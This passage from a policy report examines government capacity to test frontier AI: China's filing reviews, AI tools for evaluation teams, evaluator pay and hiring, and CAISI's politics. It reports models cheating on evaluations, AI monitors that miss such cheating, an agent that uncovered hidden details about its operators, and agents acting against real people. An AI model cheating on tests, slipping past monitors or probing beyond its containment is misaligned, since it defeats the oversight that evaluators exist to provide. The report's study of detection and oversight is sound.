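China did not have to create a new agency because the CAC already had provincial offices that supervised online platforms. Bit Wise found that the CAC's dealings with AI providers after launch resembled its older relationship with those platforms. The work falls unevenly on the provincial offices. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). If it kept that share in September and October, its office handled about 40 full filings in two months, or one every working day. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) shows that Shanghai's office also has a heavy load, though the total may refer to local registrations.

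Companies also do most of the testing. They write the questions, check thousands of answers and training items, and pay for the work, while officials review the results and try the model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its share of the testing to agencies they did not name.

Outside institutions also helped write the standard. Its roughly 40 drafting organisations include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This gave the state access to experts it did not have to employ, and it let companies help set the tests they would have to pass.

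Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether the CAC's procedure amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, cited lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the filing work like a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for chatbots and image generators offered to the public. Zhang's description fits the lighter route better.

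The CAC backs the requirement with enforcement campaigns. In 2025 the first stage of one campaign targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, and platforms in Shanghai took down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. By July 2026 another campaign had dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is more than six times the number of services on both lists in October. Many of these products may have broken rules unrelated to filing, but the figure suggests that much of the market gets little or no review before launch.

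There is no reliable public figure for how many people review filings, and neither the CAC's notices nor Bit Wise's account gives one. The number can only be estimated roughly from the volume of filings. The CAC completed 133 full filings over about 40 working days in September and October 2026. If each took one official ten working days, about 33 full-time reviewers could have done the work. At 30 days each, it would have taken about 100. The true number could easily fall outside this range, since nobody outside the system knows how long a review takes.

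The CAC appears to have been short of staff. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full review to high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC promised to simplify the process and reduce costs for companies. The growth of local registrations fits this plan, since local offices handle many simpler products. Some of the system's apparent speed may therefore come from examining more services less closely.

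### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

Of the standard's 31 risks, eight concern political or otherwise illegal content, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial offences, seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy, and two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard has no category for the main dangers that UK AISI and CAISI test for, which are skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model.

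Some dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, could still fail the test because they might count as endangering national security or promoting terrorism. But the test would only measure whether the chatbot refused to give such instructions, not whether it was able to produce them. The standard also calls for companies to audit their code and look for backdoors, which helps protect a model from attackers but does not measure the model's own ability to carry out attacks.

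Chinese authorities take these dangers more seriously in newer documents. In September 2025, China's main AI standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge useful for weapons. The framework recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training and discusses loss of human control. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter also reported that month that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological and loss-of-control risks.

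Political interest has grown too. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to losing control of AI, though contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that Chinese leaders meant the same thing by loss of control as Western researchers do.

The rules that companies must follow have changed much less. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirement in it. Under a September 2025 guide to emergencies, providers should immediately report certain serious incidents, for instance if they happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. Mondaq's examples of serious incidents are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks. The guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

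A 2026 draft standard would sort AI applications into five levels of security risk and cover harm in the physical world as well as online, according to China Briefing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that officials are also planning standards for AI agents, including security tests and limits on their autonomy. Neither the draft nor the planned standards yet require a dangerous-capability test before launch.

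State-backed institutes do test for some of these risks. The best known, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published results in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT again, found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered that risk unlikely in the near term.

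CAICT began its 2026 tests by inviting companies to sign up, and it reports most results without naming the model. Shanghai AI Lab, which is also state-backed, has published tests of frontier risks with Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. There is no public evidence that the CAC has used either institute's results to hold back a launch.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the national standard, confirmed in an interview cited by ChinAI that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. After the World AI Conference in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise found that the authorities still focused mainly on content and that the leading laboratories generally treated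 safety as a compliance matter.

### What the volume proves

On the favourable reading, China has shown that a determined state can be reviewing hundreds of AI services a year within about three years of passing its first rules. Its most impressive achievement is that companies must let officials try a chatbot before launching it in China, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot require.

The Chinese system is also easy to extend. Article 17 requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", so officials can change the tests without rewriting the measures. The CAC built its whole second layer this way. The agency could ask the few Chinese developers with the most capable models for evidence on cyber and biological risks, and send the rest through the existing process. Existing technical institutes could help.

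Sceptics can reply that only the paperwork has grown. Companies write their own test questions, and a 90 per cent pass rate makes sense for offensive answers but not for a danger where one failure could kill many people. China also had officials who could judge political content long before chatbots, but it cannot simply move them to cyber evaluations, which need scarce specialists. CSET adds that the standard's stricter requirements may be hard to enforce in a competitive industry.

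Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is much deeper than a filing review and takes six people four months. At that rate, the CAC would have needed about 1,600 evaluators to complete the 133 full filings of September and October within those two months. It would not need to examine every service so closely, but even a few dozen thorough assessments a year would require far more expertise than checking a set of answers.

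The filing requirement also applies only when a company offers a service to the public. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, and about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research would also not have to file, although automated AI research would begin with this kind of internal use. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies might launch abroad while they waited for approval at home.

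The sceptical reading is more convincing than the favourable one on expertise, but less so on access and authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the bodies with power over AI lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models. In China, the CAC can block a launch, while much of the relevant technical skill is at CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. Combining the CAC's authority with that skill might be quicker than building a new institute, but the filing totals cannot show whether it would work. A launch that the CAC delayed because of a model's cyber or biological abilities would be better evidence, but the CAC publishes only successful filings.

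## How much AI tools add to a small evaluation team

A government short of specialists can also try to get more work out of each one. If AI tools did 60 per cent of an evaluation team's work ten times as fast, 100 people could do the work of about 217. The more cautious results from software development suggest a figure nearer 130 to 150. No published study appears to measure the gain in a government evaluation team.

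### What AI does at each stage

An evaluation involves six main tasks, and AI systems help with some far more than others.

| Task | What AI systems do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (working out which harms to test for) | Search and summarise research | Choose the dangers that matter |
| Writing tests | Write code and repair faulty set-ups | Decide what would count as evidence |
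| Running tests | Fix technical faults | Set limits and keep the model contained |
| Reading transcripts | Flag cheating, refusals and errors | Read flagged cases and samples |
| Checking results | Suggest objections | Decide which objections are serious |
| Advising officials | Write up results, often unclearly | Explain what the results mean for a decision |

AI is weakest at deciding what to test, as METR found when it had models design new evaluations. Once people have designed a test, AI can write much of the code. UK AISI has also used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, a routine job that would otherwise take engineers' time.

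Running a test depends more on good ordinary software than on AI. UK AISI built a testing framework called Inspect and made it open source in April 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the model and the tools the model may use, and Inspect runs the attempts and records each one. CAISI also runs its evaluations on Inspect, so the two bodies can easily share tests and tools.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which a model tried 40 hacking challenges ten times each. The model worked in an isolated Linux environment and passed a challenge if it found a hidden string of characters. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), so the whole test could use up to a billion. UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that saves computing power by ending tests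 once their results are precise enough.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did in one attempt. Evaluators read transcripts because scores can mislead. A model may have failed because a tool was broken, or passed because it found the answer online.

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If they averaged 24 pages and a person read a page in two minutes, reading them all would take about 5,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. Reading a sample is quicker but is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in one run in 1,000, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no cases.

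CAISI therefore has AI models read the transcripts first. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that sends each transcript to three different models, with the intended solution and examples of known ways to cheat. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the messages to look at. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

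UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs on a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Dubois and colleagues give an example of why simple word searches are not enough. Models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and a few transcripts showed that they had sometimes refused to take key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals. Evaluators who overlooked the refusals would have underestimated what the models could do.

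### The reliability of AI judges

AI judges can raise false alarms and miss real cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewing models wrongly flagged some legitimate solutions to hacking challenges, and became much more reliable when given the intended solutions. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flag too much, because staff can discard false alarms but won't see the cases that reviewers miss. It considers these tools immature and expects evaluators to keep reading some transcripts themselves.

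UK AISI checked its monitor against cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much the monitor missed. It treats the monitor's results as a minimum estimate of cheating. UK AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that this extra checking delays reliable results.

An AI judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. When UK AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A judge with the same idea of what is allowed could let the same behaviour pass. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10 per cent of cases, all three will miss the same case one time in 1,000 if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if they have identical blind spots.

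Nobody seems to have measured how similar the judges' blind spots are to those of the tested models. In the meantime, evaluators can choose judges from different developers and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the judges cleared, which takes far less time than reading every transcript.

### Measured gains in software development

Software development offers the best measurements because companies keep detailed records of changes to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April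 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably did not cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Even this could be too high, because developers chose how much to use the tools, and productive developers may have used them more.

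A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising with use over the following months. A testing body that gave its staff these tools only after a crisis would therefore have to wait for much of the benefit.

Meanwhile, the extra code overloaded the people who checked it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although some defects take longer to appear.

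AI tools may not inevitably weaken human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. Such a gap would matter more for evaluators than for software companies, because careful checking is a large part of an evaluator's job.

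In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code produced with AI tools becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers using every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more code changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software.

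Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. A value well below 1 means that the two mostly have to be used together, so even unlimited AI output would bring only a limited gain.

Officials can rely on an evaluation team's findings only after someone has checked them, so the findings are more like software releases than saved code changes. The 30 per cent figure may therefore be the better guide. The comparison is still loose, because the study did not cover software that organisations build for their own use, which includes many of an evaluation team's tools.

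### Research with and without a score

The closest thing to a study of an evaluation team is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. UK AISI researchers supplied one of the questions, about the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credits for running models and separate computing power for experiments.

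The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the original authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and left more than half of their credits unspent.

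AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded to the reviews mostly by adding caveats. One UK AISI researcher called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", which would be a serious fault in advice to a minister. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written them. But a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

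The same Claude model did much better in an experiment from an Anthropic research programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct ten faults in small AI models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents devised training methods, tried them and used benchmark scores to improve them. All ten faults became less common, even on tests the agents had not seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

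The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. The corrected models also scored lower at following instructions in all ten cases, though no drop was large enough to fail the experiment's check.

Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the agents for cheating and flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Because the same model both did the work and checked it, the true number could be higher.

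Together, the two experiments suggest that agents do well when people have already built a reliable way to score their work, and badly when the agents have to decide what would count as an answer. Evaluation teams build scoring methods for dangers that nobody has measured properly. They can automate much of the work that follows, but probably less of the work of designing those methods.

### The bottleneck calculation

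If AI speeds up a share p of a team's work by a factor of s, the total speed-up is:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose p is 0.6 and s is 10. The 40 per cent of the work that AI does not affect takes as long as before, and the other 60 per cent shrinks to 6 per cent of the original time. The whole job now takes 46 per cent as long, so the speed-up is 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

Even infinitely fast tools would make the team only 2.5 times as fast, because they would leave 40 per cent of its work unaffected. Extending the existing tools to 70 per cent of the work would make the team 2.7 times as fast. A testing body should therefore worry less about having the fastest tools than about how much of its work they can help with.

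The table applies several AI speed-ups to a team of 100 and to the middle requirement of 230 technical staff, which was calculated without any time saved by AI.

| Assumption | Speed-up | Team of 100 does the work of | Staff needed to do the work of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of work is ten times as fast | 2.17 | 217 | 106 |
| The same, but checking AI output adds work equal to 10 per cent of the original total | 1.79 | 179 | 129 |
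| Main estimate from He and colleagues | 1.46 | 146 | 158 |
| 30 per cent of work is ten times as fast | 1.37 | 137 | 168 |
| Increase in releases from Demirer and colleagues | 1.30 | 130 | 177 |

The first row is close to the raw doubling at He and colleagues' company. On that assumption, UK AISI, with over 100 technical staff, could nearly meet the middle requirement without hiring anyone. This is probably too optimistic, because its staff already use some AI tools, so its present output includes part of the gain. It would still not meet the high requirement of 920. To do that with 100 people, AI would have to do about 99 per cent of the work ten times as fast.

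AI tools also change the kind of staff a team needs. In the first row, people would spend 87 per cent of their time on work that AI does not speed up, up from 40 per cent. A body that had hired mostly programmers would need more people who can judge evidence well.

The cost of the tools is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In April 2026, developers at He and colleagues' company each used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code, the company's main coding tool. At that rate, Claude Code for 100 people would cost about $1 million a year, about as much as three employees by IFP's estimate. The computing power to run the evaluations would cost extra.

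### Developers' gains from the same tools

AI companies use these tools too, often before anyone else, and METR roughly estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If developers released twice as many models that needed testing, a team working 2.17 times as fast could test a share of them only about 9 per cent larger than before. If developers released four times as many, that share would fall to about half of what it was before.

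However, evaluators mainly need to test the most capable models and check the claims on which a developer's safety case depends. This work does not grow tenfold when a company writes ten times as much code, so oversight does not have to match developers' total output. Evaluators can also reuse much of their work, since a scanner built for one model's transcripts often works on the next model's. Inspect Evals, a public collection that UK AISI started in 2024, offers dozens of ready-made tests.

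This reply is convincing for tests of finished models but much less so for monitoring automated AI research inside a company, where the number of records would grow with the amount of research. People could read only a tiny fraction of them, so oversight would depend heavily on AI judges, and nobody has measured what those judges miss.

### Government offices with security restrictions

Results from companies probably overstate what a typical government office would gain. The company that He and colleagues studied encouraged staff to use AI and set no limits on spending. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer code but by 12 per cent in older code, and the 12 per cent gain could be due to chance. UK AISI's code dates from 2023 or later, so the institute should benefit more than a department with decades-old systems.

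There is little direct evidence from government. He et al. cite a public-sector study that found no significant change in productivity. UK AISI published a pilot study of AI and productivity in February 2026, but it covered common workplace tasks, not evaluations.

Secrecy rules further limit how much the tools can help. Staff cannot normally paste classified material into a commercial service that runs on a company's servers. If this cut the share of work that AI could speed up from 60 to 30 per cent, the total speed-up would fall from a factor of 2.17 to 1.37. An office that did most of its testing on classified systems would gain even less.

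Evaluation teams have good reason to be cautious with AI agents. UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated part of its research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, all of which would interest a foreign intelligence service.

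Staff can also lose access to the tools at short notice. UK AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models when agents in its own tests acted against real people in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. That was a sensible precaution, but a team that relied on those models for everyday work would have slowed down just when it had an emergency to investigate.

A government could reduce these problems by running open-weight models on its own secure computers, so that it doesn't rely on a developer it oversees. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so staff would have somewhat weaker tools, but they could use them on classified work and would still have them in an emergency.

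## Pay, hiring and the supply of evaluators

AI tools reduce the number of evaluators a government needs, but it still has to hire good ones, and AI developers want the same people. For comparable work, the lowest salaries OpenAI and Anthropic advertise are more than one and a half times the highest that CAISI or UK AISI normally offers. Perhaps 500 to 1,300 people in the world can already run frontier evaluations, so a government that needed hundreds of them within months would struggle to hire them at any salary. Over several years it could train many more, and paying them competitively would take up little of a national budget.

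### What each employer pays

The British salaries in the table come from two 2026 adverts by the AI Security Institute, *Misuse Red Team* and *Director AISI*. CAISI's salaries come from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. The others come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, an OpenAI advert for a cyber risk researcher, and Shibu's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* (2025). Pounds are converted at $1.34, as before.

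| Post | Advertised salary | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, red team researcher or engineer | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $194,000 |
| CAISI, technical staff | | $122,000 to $197,000 |
| METR, research staff | | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber risk researcher | | $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic, red team engineer | | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| UK AISI, director | £100,000 to £162,500 | $134,000 to $218,000 |
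| OpenAI, head of preparedness | | $555,000, plus equity |

METR is a non-profit with no shares to offer, yet its lowest salary is about $53,000 above CAISI's highest. The gap with developers is wider than the table shows, because equity in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. The Star reports that many UK AISI staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. But the developers' posts are in San Francisco, where living costs and salaries are higher than in London, and UK AISI's range includes junior staff.

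The pay gap also widened in 2026. In February, OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000. By June, the bottom of the range had risen by 29 per cent and the top by 12 per cent. The top of the ordinary US federal scale rose by 1 per cent that year, from $195,200 to $197,200.

CAISI can pay up to about $228,000 for a few senior scientific posts, and IFP expects it to need these special rates for senior researchers and team leaders. Even the maximum is less than METR's starting salary.

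UK AISI gets around the civil service pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary salaries. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 on a base of £74,605, which nearly doubles specialists' pay without changing the grades of other officials. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so at that level it comes to about £21,600, instead of the £42,000 it would be if the allowance counted too.

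The EU AI Office recruited many of its first technology specialists as contract agents. Basic pay for contract agents in the highest group is very roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year. Allowances and an EU tax that is usually lower than national income tax make these salaries worth more, but they are still far below what AI developers pay.

### How many people could do the work

No workforce survey appears to count evaluators of frontier AI. The estimates below are rough, and only the minimum for UK AISI comes from a published count.

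| Employer | People able to run frontier evaluations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 100 to 150 | Published minimum, with room for a higher true number |
| CAISI | 20 to 40 | What its budget could pay for |
| Other governments | 30 to 100 | Guess |
| Non-profit and private evaluators | 120 to 420 | Assumes 12 organisations with 10 to 35 evaluators each |
| Developers' own testing teams | 200 to 600 | Assumes five developers with 40 to 120 each |
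| Total | 470 to 1,310 | |

Meeting the middle requirement of 230 technical staff in one country would take 18 to 49 per cent of this pool. Meeting the high requirement of 920 would take at least 70 per cent and might exceed the whole pool. Many of these people already do useful oversight work, so a government that hired 20 evaluators from METR might hardly change the total amount of outside testing.

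The pool is much larger if it includes people who could learn the work. For its lower grade, CAISI requires only one year of specialised experience, which can be in software engineering, and no degree. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers, so one in a thousand would be 1,700 people. Many good engineers could probably become useful evaluators within months if someone experienced trained them.

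Research leaders are harder to develop, and AI tools are a poor substitute for them. A government could therefore have plenty of applicants and still lack people to direct their work.

Nationality rules shrink the pool further, and higher salaries don't change that. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs* limits a research post to US citizens, although many researchers at American developers are foreign nationals. UK AISI may hire people of any nationality, but some of its posts require a security clearance. Applicants for those posts should normally have lived in Britain for five years, according to the institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

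### How quickly governments hire

AI specialists normally go from application to starting work in one week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). That seems implausibly fast for anyone with a notice period, but it shows how quickly the government thinks competing employers hire.

British law normally requires open competition for civil service posts. In 2024 UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, for a faster process, and the two piloted "class approvals". The commission approves a type of job and a way of assessing candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then appoint several people within those limits without seeking approval for each one, and reports the appointments afterwards. The pilot went well enough for the commission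 to raise the number of such appointments and offer the method to other organisations.

CAISI can also skip some hiring steps. Its job adverts cite a "severe shortage of candidates", which is the legal ground for hiring without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how bad the shortage is. Even with these steps removed, one CAISI post was open to applications for 25 days in December 2025, and the selection could take much longer. Neither body publishes its average time to hire.

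Federal staff cuts have probably had mixed effects. The federal government lost 377,722 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, mostly through voluntary departures, according to a Government Accountability Office finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026). The Defense Department alone lost about 27,000 technical employees from the start of the cuts to the end of 2025. Few of them could have run a frontier evaluation, but CAISI could have trained some if it had the money.

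The cuts also made government jobs look less secure. CAISI may put recruits through a one-year trial. They then lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The White House also removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Both facts could make an engineer less likely to choose CAISI over an offer from OpenAI.

### Why some people accept less

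UK AISI has nevertheless attracted senior people. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI team leader.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help coordinate a response. He also thought he would have more influence at AISI than on a developer's safety team, because so few senior researchers worked on policy, and nearly everyone he consulted agreed. He had been uneasy, too, that safety work inside a developer could speed up AI progress.

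UK AISI offers researchers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and direct contact with the prime minister's office. They can also publish and work with outside groups. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he wrongly expected to give up technical research when he left DeepMind.

These attractions explain how the institute hired its first hundred specialists, but they may be less effective in recruiting the next hundred, because the people most willing to take a large pay cut have probably already applied. The incidents of 2026 may have persuaded others to apply, but there is no published count of applications to confirm this.

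### Length of stay

Britain's quick appointments are usually temporary. Between April and October 2025, UK AISI reported 15 appointments at or above the pay or grade of a senior civil service director, all for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, 2025). They included the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. Below that level, most such appointments also last no more than two years (Civil Service Commission, 2024).

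If the 15 terms began around when the institute reported them, they will all end between April and October 2027. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research that year. The institute may be able to keep these people by running open competitions for their posts, but they would be deciding whether to stay just when developers were competing hardest to hire people with their skills.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes a departure rate. Irving announced that he was leaving UK AISI after about two years, for family reasons, to start a non-profit in California. He will continue to advise the institute and says that government friction has lessened over time, so his departure is not evidence of bad conditions. But the institute had to look for a replacement, and few people could do his job. It also advertised for a director in June 2026 and asked candidates to expect to stay three years,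 though this is not binding.

### Tours of duty, secondments and contracts

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and that this would take resources, FedScoop reports. Short tours suit specialists who might leave an AI developer for two years but not permanently.

The drawback is that, under the earlier assumptions, security clearance and training take up a CAISI recruit's first nine months. A two-year tour leaves 15 months for classified work, and a four-year tour leaves 39. To keep 230 people doing that work at any time, CAISI would need about 370 staff on two-year tours but only about 280 on four-year tours. CAISI can already extend appointments to a total of four years, and clearing candidates before they start would remove most of the remaining delay.

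A wider federal programme, Tech Force, began recruiting about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms in December 2025. FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills* reports that the Energy Department first wanted ten developers but was seeking only two people, partly because of its budget. More than 100 people applied for one post and about 175 for the other, so money limited hiring more than the supply of applicants did, at least for general technical work. The programme's Pentagon branch pays up to $197,200, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent*, so it does not solve the pay problem for frontier specialists.

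Secondments can get around a salary cap because the original employer can keep paying the person. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits. IFP regards these secondments as a stopgap that could not staff even its limited version of CAISI. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation that uses money from philanthropists and companies to pay for fellowships at NIST.

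Contracts with outside evaluators avoid the pay cap, and CAISI also invites guest researchers and non-profit partners. A contract is useful for one difficult test but less useful for building a permanent team, because when the work ends, the agency may lose what the contractor learned.

### Staff who come from developers or return to them

Former employees of a developer know where its weaknesses are likely to be, but they may also own its shares. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the British taskforce. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. If a government requires every recruit to sell such shares, some of the best candidates will lose far more than their salary, but recruits who keep them may profit from a favourable test result.

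CAISI requires staff to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests. Barring staff from testing their former employer's models is a sensible compromise for a large team, but in a team of six with three former OpenAI employees, it would halve the number available to test OpenAI's next model.

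The conflict of interest is harder to manage when people leave. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently now, and short contracts make this more likely. Tech Force makes returning to industry part of the arrangement. Its partners, including OpenAI, can nominate employees for a tour in government, and they promise to consider participants for jobs afterwards.

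British officials must follow rules on the jobs they take after leaving. The Civil Service Commission has provided independent advice on them since October 2025, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. A government can impose a waiting period, but a six-month wait after a two-year contract would make the job much less attractive. Paying evaluators during the wait would be fairer and cost little for a team of this size.

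### What competitive pay would cost

Raising the pay of all 230 technical staff in the middle requirement from $195,200 to METR's top salary of $450,000 would add about $59 million a year. Paying them all $850,000, the top of Anthropic's range, would add about $151 million. At that higher salary, the whole body would cost around $270 million a year before extra payroll costs, which is less than 0.004 per cent of federal spending. A government would not have to match developers' pay in full, since UK AISI hired over 100 technical staff without doing so.

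Congress could remove the legal obstacle by letting CAISI set its own pay scales. It already does this for the main federal bank regulators because they compete with banks for staff. Some members, though, would object to evaluators who earned more than the president's $400,000.

Developers could respond by raising their own offers, as OpenAI did within four months. This would hurt a government most in a crisis, when the number of experienced evaluators is almost fixed and higher pay mainly moves them between employers. Over two or three years, higher pay and more junior posts would bring in engineers from other fields, and experienced evaluators would have time to train them. The supply of evaluators therefore limits how many a government can hire in a sudden surge, but over several years a shortage is mostly the result of governments choosing not to spend enough on hiring them, though Britain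 has spent more than the United States.

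## Political limits on budgets and independence

In June and July 2026, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat and the president's science adviser all said CAISI should have more money. In early December, CAISI still had $10 million a year and an acting director, and it had stopped publishing its assessments. A testing body can therefore stay small even when hardly anyone in power argues that it should. These political obstacles can disappear within a year, but rebuilding what the body lost usually takes longer.

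### CAISI's year

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Most people qualified for the job have worked for one of a handful of developers, so a quarrel with one company can rule out many of the best candidates.

According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Chris Fall, who led the centre at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

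In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House had restricted the centre as national security concerns grew. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA the main role in classified cyber testing.

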